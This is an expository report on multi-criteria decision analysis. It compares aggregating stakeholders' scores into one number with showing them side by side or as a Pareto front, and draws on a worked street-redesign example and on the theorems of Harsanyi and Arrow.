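# Stakeholder disagreement in multi-objective decisions: showing it side by side or combining it into one score

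## Options, stakeholders and scores

A multi-objective decision is a choice among options that differ in several respects, such as cost, safety and noise. A council makes one when it redesigns a road, as does a company when it picks a supplier. Usually no option is best in every respect, so someone has to decide how much of one objective to sacrifice for another, and the people affected by the decision (the stakeholders) tend to disagree about this. An analyst who has gathered their judgements can use a formula to combine them into one score for each option, or show them to the decision-maker separately and leave the trade-off open. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the branch of decision analysis for such problems, has methods for both.

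### The parts of a decision

Options are the possible courses of action, and criteria are the respects in which people judge them. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the Government Analysis Function's handbook for British civil servants, sets out both in a performance matrix, a table with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. Each cell holds the option's level on that criterion, such as the number of calls a response service can handle per hour. Analysts should take the levels from evidence, and from subject-matter experts where evidence is lacking. Stakeholders supply the preferences, and analysts should not rely on their judgement for the levels. A stakeholder group is a set of people who share an interest in the outcome and whose evaluation the analyst records together.

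Calls per hour and metres of road cannot be added together, so analysts convert levels into scores on a common scale. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's Green Book on appraising public spending, gives the best option on each criterion 100, the worst 0 and the others scores in between. Each criterion then gets a weight that sets how much it counts. The weight should reflect the difference between the worst and best available options on that criterion. Safety matters a great deal in a family car, for example, but it should get little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe.

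Small changes in weights can reverse a close ranking. In the supplement's worked table, with weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent on four criteria, the leading option beats the runner-up by 85 to 78.5. Moving five points of weight from each of the first and fourth criteria to the second puts the runner-up ahead by 83 to 82.5.

### Two steps inside one score

Those weights express one point of view. When several people supply their own, a single score needs a further act of combination, and Salo and Hämäläinen (2010), in *Multicriteria Decision Analysis in Group Decision Processes*, write the two steps out separately. For one person, the value of option $x$ is

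$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. For a group it is

$$V(x) = \sum_k W_k \sum_i w_{ki} \, v_{ki}(x_i)$$

The inner sum is person $k$'s overall score. The outer sum multiplies each person's score by $W_k$, that person's importance, and adds the results. The lowercase weights show, for example, how much noise a resident would put up with for a safer crossing. The capital weights show how much that resident counts relative to a shopkeeper, which cannot be worked out from either person's own trade-offs.

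Once the outer sum is done, a reader who sees only the result can't separate the weighting of criteria from the averaging across people. Suppose two people judge options on safety and cheapness. One gives safety 90% of the weight and cheapness 10%, and the other does the reverse. An option that scores 5 on both criteria gets 5 from each person. An option that scores 10 on safety and 0 on cheapness gets 9 from the first person and 1 from the second, so its mean is also 5. If everyone accepts the same criterion scores, the group's mean is the score that one person with the average weights would give.

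In *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation (SMCE)*, Munda (2003) makes a similar distinction in public planning, treating conflict between the dimensions of a problem as technical and conflict between people's legitimate values as social. Munda expects each to have its own compromise solution. In a study of Palermo's water supply, specialists from several disciplines found a common language once they had a list of criteria for judging drought plans, but households, farms and industry still competed for the same water. The criteria included financial cost, hygienic risk and the flow that a river's ecosystem needs.

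Stakeholder groups may not share the same criteria. Keller, Simon and Wang (2009), in *Multiple-Objective Decision Analysis Involving Multiple Stakeholders*, use one list of objectives with different weights for water planning in Arizona. For a company's choice of tuna supplier, they build separate lists for the company, the environmentalists and the San Diego fishing fleet because their aims differed too much for one list. With separate lists, only the parties' overall scores can be shown side by side.

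### The street example

In an invented example, a council is considering whether to rebuild a street. It can keep the present street, S, or choose one of four designs, A to D. Four stakeholder groups of equal size give every option an overall score from 0 to 10. These scores already reflect how each group weighs its own criteria, so the example deals only with the step from one group's view to several.

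| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (present street) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 |

Option A has the highest mean score, but it is the only option that leaves a group worse off than now, since group 4 falls from 5 to 2. Option B gives every group a modest gain. Option C does nothing for three groups but greatly helps the fourth.

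### Dominance and the Pareto front

The council can discard some options without weighing one group against another. One option dominates another if it matches or beats it in every respect and beats it in at least one. B dominates D, because group 3 scores them equally and the other three groups prefer B. The council can also discard the present street, since B, C and D each dominate it. That leaves A, B and C. Moving from any of these to any other option lowers at least one group's score. The options that no available option dominates make up the Pareto front. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, call the options themselves the Pareto set and keep "front" for the points that represent them on a graph of the objectives. This report uses "Pareto front" for both.

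The Green Book supplement illustrates dominance with an option that comes last on every criterion, which is a narrow special case. Removing only such options would leave the street table unchanged, because group 4 puts A below S. In the supplement's own worked table, the weakest option scores 0, 20, 0 and 0, so it is not last on the second criterion, although the leading option beats it on all four.

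Dominance depends only on comparisons between scores from the same group. Taking a mean across groups also requires assuming that a point from group 1 is worth as much as a point from group 4. Suppose the analyst rescales each group's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest 10, as analysts customarily do with scores on a single criterion. C's mean is then 2.5 and D's about 3.2, which reverses their order, but the front is still A, B and C.

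That front is based on stakeholders' scores, but an engineer could draw another based on criteria such as construction cost, collisions and noise. A front over criteria needs no weights, only agreement on which direction is better, whereas a front over stakeholders' scores requires each group to have already combined its criteria. The two fronts can contain different options. Suppose D costs less than every other option, including upkeep of the present street. D then belongs on any front that has cost among its criteria, even though every group, taking cost into account, likes B at least as well.

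If all groups accept the same facts, agree on which direction is better for each criterion and give every criterion some weight, the stakeholders' front must lie within the criteria front, because an option that beats another on the criteria also beats it for every group. This may not hold when people disagree about direction. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) describes such a disagreement in a study of how a German university campus could decarbonise its energy supply. The study counted a greater diversity of energy sources as better, but one stakeholder gave that criterion a weight of zero because more kinds of technology would need more staff. An option that is beaten on the study's criteria can still be the favourite of someone who holds that view strongly enough.

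Analysts often use objectives to represent parties, which blurs the difference between the two fronts. Osika and colleagues give the example of four reservoirs on the Nile, where the objectives include reducing the water deficit in Egypt and Sudan and increasing hydropower in Egypt and Ethiopia. Because Egypt has a stake in both water and power, a front over those objectives leaves both Egypt's own trade-off and the one between the countries unresolved.

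### Why the scores differ

Group 4 may have given design A a score of 2 for several reasons. It may expect more traffic from A than the other groups do, which is a disagreement about facts that a traffic study might settle. Perhaps everyone expects the same traffic but group 4 minds noise more, which is a disagreement about values. Or the traffic may run past only group 4's doors, which creates a conflict of interests. One way to tell values from interests is to ask whether group 4's members would score A differently if they swapped houses with group 1. They would if interests explain the score, but they would still give A a 2 if values explain it.

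Researchers classify stakeholder disagreement in different ways. According to *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei, 2023), Belton and Pictet (1997) traced differing preferences to uncertainty, misunderstanding and conflict. The first two come largely from missing or partial information. Conflict, in their sense, covers different values or priorities and does not separate out differences of interest. Dias and Clímaco (2005), in *Dealing with imprecise information in group multicriteria decisions*, come closer to making that distinction. In what they call a group decision, the members share fundamental objectives even if their priorities diverge. In a negotiation, as between buyer and seller, the objectives are opposed, each side hides its limits and either may walk away. Dias and Clímaco acknowledge that the boundary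 between the two is fuzzy.

The practical difference is still large. Görs (2024), in a dissertation on group decisions, gives the example of doctors on a tumour board, who want the same thing for the patient and can resolve conflicting evaluations by pooling what they know. Parties with different goals have to negotiate, and more information may only show them more exactly what each stands to lose.

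Measurement noise is variation in scores that doesn't come from disagreement. For example, someone might fill in the wrong box, or score the same design 6 on Monday and 7 on Friday. People may also interpret a criterion differently when nobody has defined its scale, a risk that the Government Analysis Function accepts only in light-touch work. Under the Green Book supplement, analysts check individual scores for obvious errors and then discuss outliers in a workshop. If people still disagree afterwards, the analysts record the reasons and later test whether the disagreement affects the ranking.

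Noise affects some methods more than others. If group 3 had given D a 7 instead of a 6, B would no longer dominate D and D would join the front, but D's mean would rise only from 5.75 to 6. It would take an error much larger than one point to explain group 4's score of 2. The use of a mean also depends on why the scores differ. Averaging several traffic forecasts produces another forecast, often a better one, while averaging one group's gain with another's loss means deciding how to count them.

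It is seldom clear from real scores why stakeholders disagree, but a study can hold some of the possible causes fixed. Bergup and colleagues ranked 691 possible energy systems for the campus separately for each of eleven stakeholders. Every ranking used the same performance predictions, so the differences came from what the stakeholders said they valued and any noise from the interviews. No system ranked in the top tenth for all eleven stakeholders, and the cheapest ranked there for only three. Stakeholders with similar rankings did not come from the same institutional groups. One or two people spoke for each group, which is too few to show how united such groups usually are, but the result is a reason not to assume that members of one group score alike.

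### Sharing, aggregating and comparing

Belton and Pictet distinguished three procedures for handling differences among a group's members. In sharing, the members talk until they reach a common judgement, such as one set of weights, and the analyst then treats them as a single decision-maker. In aggregating, each member supplies separate judgements and the analyst combines them without negotiation. In comparing, the judgements stay separate and serve as a basis for discussion. Mohammadi and colleagues see aggregating as a complement to comparing, for use when discussion has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. They add that aggregating may be the only workable procedure when a municipality consults a whole town.

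Dias and Clímaco distinguish combining people's inputs, such as their weights, from working out each person's results and combining those. The mean in the street table combines results. Groups can also mix the procedures. *Supporting groups in sorting decisions* (Damart, Dias and Mousseau, 2007) describes a method for problems such as sorting loan applications into "reject", "accept conditionally" and "accept". Each member first sorts some sample applications privately. An analyst works out what share of the members would accept each placement, and the group then tries to agree on where to place one or a few applications at a time. Software checks that at least one set of weights could still produce all the placements agreed so far.

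Sharing can come before any of the four positions on how to present disagreement, which differ in how they treat what the members have not settled among themselves. The first is to aggregate across criteria and across people until each option has one number. The second is to show the Pareto front, using dominance to shorten the list without weighing the front's dimensions against each other, and leave the decision-maker to compare the remaining options. The third is to present the groups side by side, aggregating within each group at most and comparing across groups, as in the street table without its last column. The fourth is to combine in part, aggregating only where a common measure seems defensible, or only among options that keep every group above some minimum, and comparing the rest.

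## The case for a single score

A council that rebuilds a street has to build one design, and in picking it the council puts some groups and some criteria ahead of others. Defenders of a single score want the council to do this weighing in the open, with a formula that treats every option alike. The usual formula is the additive model, which merges the sums over criteria and over people into one:

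$$V(x) = \sum_k \sum_i W_k \, w_{ki} \, v_{ki}(x_i)$$

An option's score is the weighted sum of its values across every group $k$ and criterion $i$. In *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, Wolfert (2026) multiplies each group's weight, $W_k$, by the weight that group gives a criterion, $w_{ki}$, to get one effective weight, and makes all the effective weights sum to 1. If four groups count equally and one of them puts half its weight on safety, the effective weight of safety for that group is 0.25 × 0.5, or an eighth of the total.

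### Where the weights come from

A weight should reflect how much its criterion can change, so an analyst learns little from hearing that safety matters more than cost. Keeney and Raiffa, whose *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard treatment of the additive model, wanted analysts to ask about specific changes in the criteria instead.

Suppose that across the five street options, collisions range from 12 a year down to 4, cost from £5 million down to £2 million, and noise from 66 decibels down to 58. The analyst asks a resident to imagine a street that is worst on all three criteria and choose one to improve to its best level. The resident picks collisions, so that improvement gets 100 points. The resident then judges the other improvements against it, giving 60 points to the saving in cost and 40 to the cut in noise. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights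 of 0.5 for collisions, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for noise.

If scores rise evenly along each range, these weights imply prices. One fewer collision per year adds 0.5/8, or 0.0625, to the resident's score, and saving £1 million adds 0.1. So the resident values one collision a year at £625,000 of the budget, and a decibel at £250,000. The analyst reads these figures back to the resident, who changes the points if the figures seem absurd.

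The ranges matter because the prices depend on them. Suppose the council drops the noisiest and quietest options, so that noise varies by only 2 decibels instead of 8. The weight on noise, relative to the other weights, should then fall to a quarter of its previous value. An analyst who leaves it at 0.2 has raised the price of a decibel from £250,000 to £1 million without consulting anyone.

Keeney and Raiffa also elicited weights through gambles. The resident compares a street that is best on collisions and worst on everything else with a gamble that gives the best of everything with probability $p$ and the worst of everything otherwise. The weight on collisions is the value of $p$ at which the resident finds the two options equally good.

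Adding scores across criteria assumes that the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. This assumption fails for a resident who would accept more noise for a lower cost only if collisions are already rare. The analyst then has to redefine the criteria or use a formula with interaction terms. Adding across groups similarly assumes that the trade-off between groups 1 and 2 stays the same however badly group 4 does.

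### From unavoidable trade-offs to computed ones

The practical argument for the formula is that the council must choose one option, and any choice gives up something that another option would have offered to some group or on some criterion. Other people can check these trade-offs only if the council has written them down, so the analyst should record them and compute the result.

A street can have only one layout, so decision-makers have to choose one option. In *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics*, Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert (2026) make the same point about delivery routes and offshore vessel schedules, where the operator needs a single plan. The need to choose one option is weaker when decision-makers can wait for a better design or use different options in different places.

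The street table shows what people give up when they choose one option over another. Moving from A to B lowers the scores of groups 1, 2 and 3 by two points each and raises group 4's score by four. If the first three groups count equally, someone who adds up weighted scores and prefers B to A must give group 4 at least 1.5 times the weight of each other group. Moving from B to C lowers the first three groups' scores by five points in total and raises group 4's by three, so someone who prefers B to C must give group 4 at most 1.67 times the weight. B has the highest total only when group 4's relative weight is between these two limits.

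A councillor who votes for B probably holds no view that exact. The councillor may refuse to leave any group worse off than now, which rules out A, and then prefer B to C because B helps everybody. This rule has no fixed exchange rate between groups. So although every choice gives something up, the chooser may not have applied a set of weights, even if an analyst can find weights that would have produced the same choice.

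The strongest argument for a single score is that critics can check the weights behind it. Once a value of £625,000 per collision is written down, a critic can compare it with what the same council paid for safety on the last road, or work out how far it would have to change before another design won. Unwritten judgement is harder to test, although critics can still examine the council's reasons and infer at least a range of weights from its past choices. The risk of asking for explicit weights is that a person with no settled view will still give an analyst a number, which will then look firmer than the view behind it.

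Even if all of this holds, it shows only that somebody should state the trade-offs. The groups can supply their own $w_{ki}$, and whoever has the authority to set the group weights $W_k$ should do so. An analyst who sets them all to a quarter because the groups are the same size has made a political decision. The analyst can safely compute only how the winner depends on the group weights. A wins if group 4 counts less than 1.5 times as much as the others, B wins between 1.5 and 1.67, and C wins above that.

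Defenders of the formula can accept this division of labour. They can add that nobody can reliably do the sums for twelve options and nine criteria in their head, and that simple formulas often beat unaided judgement, on evidence reviewed in a later section. A council that dislikes the result can still overrule it and say why. This argument supports computing a score from weights that accountable people have supplied, and showing which changes to the weights would change the result. Showing that a reasonable council must have such weights would take a stronger argument.

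### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that anyone who handles risk coherently on a group's behalf and respects the group's unanimous preferences must rank options by a single score, a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to expected utility theory, a coherent person chooses among prospects as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the prospect with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms. The preferences must cover every pair of prospects, contain no cycles and have no sudden jumps. They must also satisfy independence, which means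 that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of those two the person prefers.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the premises as follows:

- Each individual's preferences over prospects obey the axioms.
- So do the preferences of the social observer, the person or institution that judges for the group.
- If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer. If at least one individual prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first (the Pareto principle).

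It follows that for any utility functions $U_1, \dots, U_n$ that represent the individuals and any $W$ that represents the observer, there are positive constants $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every prospect $p$,

$$W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + \dots + a_n U_n(p) + b$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann would enjoy an apple and Bob a strawberry. The observer chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Both gambles give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither of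 them cares which gamble the observer picks, so by the Pareto principle the observer must be indifferent too.

The observer also obeys expected utility theory, so that indifference can be written as an equation. Let the outcome in which both get coconuts have a value of 0. Half the value of "apple and strawberry" must then equal half the value of "apple for Ann alone" plus half the value of "strawberry for Bob alone". Doubling both sides shows that the value of helping both is the sum of the values of helping each. The Pareto principle also makes each of those values proportional to the person's own utility. If Ann finds an apple as good as a 70% chance of a banana, then giving Ann the apple is worth 70% of what giving her the banana is worth. The observer can choose only the weights, which set how much a banana for Ann counts against a banana for Bob.

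This version of the proof assumes that the observer can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Five street designs do not cover every such combination, so a council would also have to judge hypothetical ones. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that there is a proof without this assumption, but it takes more algebra and may leave the weights undetermined.

This supports the additive model because it derives the sum over people from premises about risk and unanimity that do not mention adding. It does not supply the weights, and Mongin and Pivato stress that each observer may have a different set. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk put everyone on one utility scale by also assuming a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's.

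The theorem also applies only to utilities that reflect preferences between gambles, and few questionnaires ask for these. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, a group would give a 5 to an option that it finds exactly as good as a coin toss between an option rated 0 and one rated 10.

### Sen's and Diamond's objections

Economists hailed Harsanyi's theorems as pathbreaking for social ethics until Amartya Sen argued that they had little to do with it, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount. Sen questioned what the utilities measure, not the mathematics. If someone prefers a sure $500 to a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing, their utility function rises more from nothing to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. This may show only that the person dislikes risk, not that the first $500 brings more satisfaction than the second.

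Adding utilities can produce a different ranking from adding well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. The equal split has the higher total utility, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. So Harsanyi's premises are compatible with utilitarianism, which maximises total well-being, but also with giving priority to the worse off.

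Mongin and Pivato reply that Sen's argument shows only that the axioms do not guarantee that utility measures well-being, and that further assumptions could establish that it does. One candidate is Bernoulli's hypothesis that a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected well-being is higher. This looks implausible at first because it implies that a sure amount of well-being is no better than an even chance of double that amount or nothing. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that differences in well-being may have no definite size until people choose a way to measure them, in which case they are free to define the size through gambles. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that both Sen and Weymark had overlooked, but finds the proposal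 inadequate as a normative argument.

Another objection is that Harsanyi's weights may change whenever someone's utility function does, which would make them useless as a standing policy. Mongin (1994) proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem that covers many possible sets of preferences at once, and later work in that framework yields weights that stay the same across those sets.

Sen's objection is a smaller problem for an analyst than for a utilitarian, because the observer must still rank options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. But the analyst cannot call that sum total welfare, and the theorem does not justify adding up satisfaction ratings that nobody has tied to preferences between gambles.

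Peter Diamond attacked the premise that the observer should obey expected utility theory. Suppose two people want something that only one can have, and the observer can either toss a coin for it or give it to the first person. If having it is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, the expected total is 1 either way, so an observer who adds up utilities is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. Similarly, if a council must send a bypass past one of two similar streets and uses an additive score, drawing lots scores no higher than picking a street outright.

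Harsanyi replied that a social observer is not exempt from ordinary standards of rationality. Sen pointed out that this begs the question, since the example tests those standards. Harsanyi's deeper reply was that the second person has already had a fair chance in the "great lottery of life", which decided who would be who. Grant and colleagues (2010), in work that Mongin and Pivato discuss, answer that a lottery over identities and a lottery over outcomes need not follow the same axioms.

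Mongin and Pivato also show that the problem remains even if the observer rejects most of expected utility theory. Anyone who thinks it equally good for either person to win, and who judges a gamble by the outcome in each case, will still see no advantage in the toss. To prefer the toss, an observer has to value the chance of winning itself. An analyst could try to capture this by scoring the fairness of the procedure as another criterion, but would then have to give it a weight.

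The most serious limit for practical decisions is that Harsanyi's argument assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that if two people with different utilities also disagree about probabilities, no observer can both obey the expected utility axioms and respect every unanimous preference. The problem is that people can agree for incompatible reasons. In Mongin and Pivato's example, one person thinks an event 60% likely, and gains 20 if it happens and loses 10 if it doesn't. The other thinks it 40% likely, and loses 10 if it happens and gains 20 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 8, so both favour the project, although at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Shopkeepers may likewise back a new road because they expect more traffic, while residents back it because they expect less. An analyst can avoid this problem by settling the forecasts first and combining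 preferences only over agreed consequences. The British civil service handbook's rule that performance levels should come from evidence, not stakeholders, has the same effect.

### What Arrow's theorem covers

People often cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem against any attempt to combine preferences. Arrow considered rules that take in one ranking of the options from each person and produce a social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists five conditions on such a rule:

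- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- Ordering: the social ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ ranks above $y$ socially.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how individuals rank $x$ against $y$.
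- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences the social ranking follows whatever everyone prefers.

Arrow proved that with at least two people and at least three options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options, for example, fails the ordering condition. If three people rank three options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

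The mean in the street table avoids this problem because it doesn't depend only on rankings. Suppose group 3 gave design A a 7 instead of an 8 and group 4 gave it a 0 instead of a 2. Each group would still rank the five options as before, but A's mean would fall from 7 to 6.25, below B's 6.5. A rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both cases, but the mean does not, because it also uses how much each group prefers one option to another.

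Arrow left this information out deliberately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he thought it senseless to add one person's utility to another's, because nothing determines how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference. Measuring strength separately for each person does not help, since Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when everyone has their own utility scale but the scales are not comparable. If the scales are comparable, weighted sums can be used, and they satisfy suitably restated versions of all Arrow's conditions. So the theorem does not prove that a single score is impossible, but anyone defending one needs a way to compare strengths of preference between people.

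### Comparing one group's points with another's

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes between comparing levels (whether group 4 is worse off than group 1) and comparing differences (whether group 4 would lose more from design A than group 1 would gain). A sum requires comparable differences, and so a common unit, but not a common zero. Rules based on the worst-off group, such as maximin, require comparable levels.

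The street table shows how much hangs on the unit. Adding 10 to every score from group 4 raises all five means by 2.5 and changes nothing else. Doubling group 4's scores changes the winner:

| Option | Groups 1 to 3, total | Group 4 | Mean | Group 4 doubled | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| A | 26 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 7.5 |
| B | 20 | 6 | 6.5 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 8.25 |
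| D | 18 | 5 | 5.75 | 10 | 7 |

Group 4's ranking and the proportions between its preferences are the same in both versions, but the winner changes from A to C. Doubling group 4's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight. Nobody can tell from the total whether group 4 cares more, uses bigger numbers or was given more weight.

Lionel Robbins argued influentially in 1932 against comparing such units, because people can observe only their own minds directly, and many economists still accept this argument. Harsanyi replies that people make these comparisons all the time, as when someone with a spare concert ticket asks which friend would enjoy it most. He argues that differences in people's tastes come from their genes, upbringing and experience, so the same psychological laws link everyone's circumstances and character to their utility. We know those laws poorly and will often misjudge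 people from other backgrounds, but Harsanyi holds that the possibility of error doesn't make these judgements meaningless. He concedes that some cases are hard, such as telling whether admirers of an esoteric art form enjoy it as much as they claim.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing people's happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can notice, an idea that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. If every noticeable increase counts the same, analysts could in principle count them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a more sensitive person would then gain more from the same rise in income, only because that person notices more increases.

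Harsanyi's defence is good enough for large differences. Few people would doubt that losing a home outweighs losing a parking space. The defence is much weaker when a ranking depends on whether group 4's points are worth 1.4 or 1.6 times group 1's, as the ranking of A and B does.

### The Delft school's valid scales

Rogier Wolfert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology are among the firmest current defenders of a single aggregate score. They believe measurement theory can settle which scores may be added, and they build on preference function modelling, Barzilai's theory of which arithmetic operations are valid on preference scores. Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, starts from the claim that preference scores have no natural zero. Only differences between scores carry meaning, and only relative to other differences. Replacing every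 score $p$ on a criterion with $ap + b$, where $a$ is positive, therefore leaves the information unchanged.

Wolfert adds three requirements. All criteria must share a common unit and a common zero, and equivalent inputs must never lead to conflicting rankings. To meet them, the analyst subtracts the criterion's mean from each score, divides by the criterion's standard deviation, and takes a weighted sum:

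$$z_i(x) = \frac{p_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad P(x) = \sum_i w_i \, z_i(x)$$

Wolfert claims that this is the only valid aggregate and uses a choice between two jobs to show how others can mislead. Job A scores 15 for growth opportunities and pays 50,000. Job B scores 20 and pays 45,000. Growth has a weight of 0.6 and salary 0.4. A weighted mean of the raw figures puts A ahead by 20,009 to 18,012. If the salaries are entered in thousands, B is ahead by 30 to 29. The standardised scores put B ahead in both cases, by 0.2 to −0.2.

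This is a problem with careless analysis more than with the additive model. Keeney and Raiffa would never have multiplied a weight by a raw salary. Scoring the better job 100 and the worse one 0 on each criterion puts B ahead by 60 to 40, whatever the currency unit. Wolfert acknowledges that scaling by the range in this way is also unaffected by a change from $p$ to $ap + b$, but rejects it because it lacks a common zero and produces ties. Yet moving a criterion's zero adds the same amount to every option's total, so it cannot change a ranking. The important difference between the two methods is the unit, which is the full range in one and the standard deviation in the other. The claim that only differences matter doesn't favour either unit. The range is more practical because people can say what a move from the worst option to the best is worth to them, while few could say what a move of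 one standard deviation is worth.

The choice of unit matters even more between groups. Applying Wolfert's formula to the overall scores in the street table keeps A and B in the first two places but moves C below D. Group 4's scores vary the most, with a standard deviation of 2.2 against 1.5 for groups 1 and 2 and 1.1 for group 3, so standardising shrinks group 4's points the most. This correction is fair if group 4 merely uses the scale more freely, but if group 4 has more at stake, it removes that information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) that supports keeping differences in stakes. In a vote between two options, total utility is highest when each person's vote counts in proportion to what that person stands to gain or lose.

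Standardised scores also depend on which options are included. Suppose the council adds two designs that groups 1, 2 and 3 each score 0 and group 4 scores 5. The present street dominates both. All four groups' scores for the original five options stay the same, but the new zeros widen the spread of the first three groups' scores, so each of their points counts for less and B overtakes A. Timp and colleagues meet the same effect in their search software, which scores candidates against the current pool. They keep putting the best solution found so far back into the pool so that it stays comparable. A council told that the ranking is unique might not realise that this holds only for a given set of options.

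Timp and colleagues tested the method on nine standard benchmark problems at 16 levels of difficulty, 56 delivery-routing problems and ten synthetic vessel-scheduling problems. When stakeholders' preferences conflicted, searching directly for the highest aggregate score beat the rival methods, including a weighted sum of raw objectives. The advantage was much smaller when preferences were aligned. These findings are useful for search, but they cannot show that the aggregate score is the right goal, because the tests assumed it was. Timp and colleagues also argue that filtering options by Pareto dominance can remove the option that stakeholders, as a group, most prefer.

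### One number for the public

Another argument for a single score is that it attracts attention. When the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq was preparing the United Nations Development Programme's first *Human Development Report*, published in 1990, gross national product (GNP) dominated comparisons between countries. Ul Haq wanted a rival index that combined life expectancy, education and income. Sen, who was advising on the report, objected that one crude number could not capture something as complex as human development. Ul Haq agreed that the index would be crude but thought that only another single number could compete with GNP, because readers would admire a set of tables and go on using GNP. Sen helped create the Human Development Index, and in the 1999 report he wrote that ul Haq had been right and that the index had drawn readers to the rest of the report.

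The episode supports publishing a summary number alongside its components, which is how the index was published. It offers less support for using such a number to make decisions, because nobody has to use the index to choose between Norway and Niger. An error in its weights therefore does not by itself lead to a clinic being closed or a road being built.

The index also shows that people can examine a trade-off once it is stated. After the programme changed the formula in 2010, the economist Martin Ravallion calculated the monetary value that the new formula implicitly put on an extra year of life and found it far lower in poor countries than in rich ones. He could do this only because the formula was public. But most readers of the rankings had never seen that value, so publishing a formula doesn't ensure that its users understand it.

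### Averaging forecasts and averaging interests

Some of the appeal of a mean comes from its success with factual estimates. Suppose four engineers forecast that a redesigned street will carry 9,000, 10,000, 11,500 and 9,500 vehicles a day, and the true figure turns out to be 10,500. Their mean is 10,000, which misses by 500, while three of the four miss by 1,000 or more. There is a general reason for this. If $t$ is the true value, $f_k$ are the $n$ forecasts and $\bar f$ is their mean, then

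$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (f_k - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. The mean forecast's squared error is therefore never larger than that average, and the improvement tends to be greatest when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

Averaging has limits even here. If the engineers all take their estimates from one traffic model, they err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't cancel their errors. Averaging can also lose information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people both assign probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% to three states of the world, exactly one of which is the true one. One then learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is. Each now gives the second state only 4%, and so does their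 average, but if they shared their evidence they would know that the second state is the true one.

When scores reflect stakeholders' interests, there is no common true value $t$ to estimate. Group 1's 9 for design A and group 4's 2 may both be accurate reports of how A would affect each group, and no further evidence would make them converge. Mongin and Pivato argue that an observer can dispute people's probabilities by pointing to evidence, but that their utilities are neither correct nor incorrect. The mean of 7 therefore doesn't cancel out any errors.

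## Showing the Pareto front and leaving the choice open

An analyst who does not want to average three groups' gains with a fourth group's loss can still shorten the council's list by dropping the present street and design D, which B dominates. Defenders of the Pareto front think the analyst should then do little more than show how A, B and C differ and let whoever has the authority to decide pick one.

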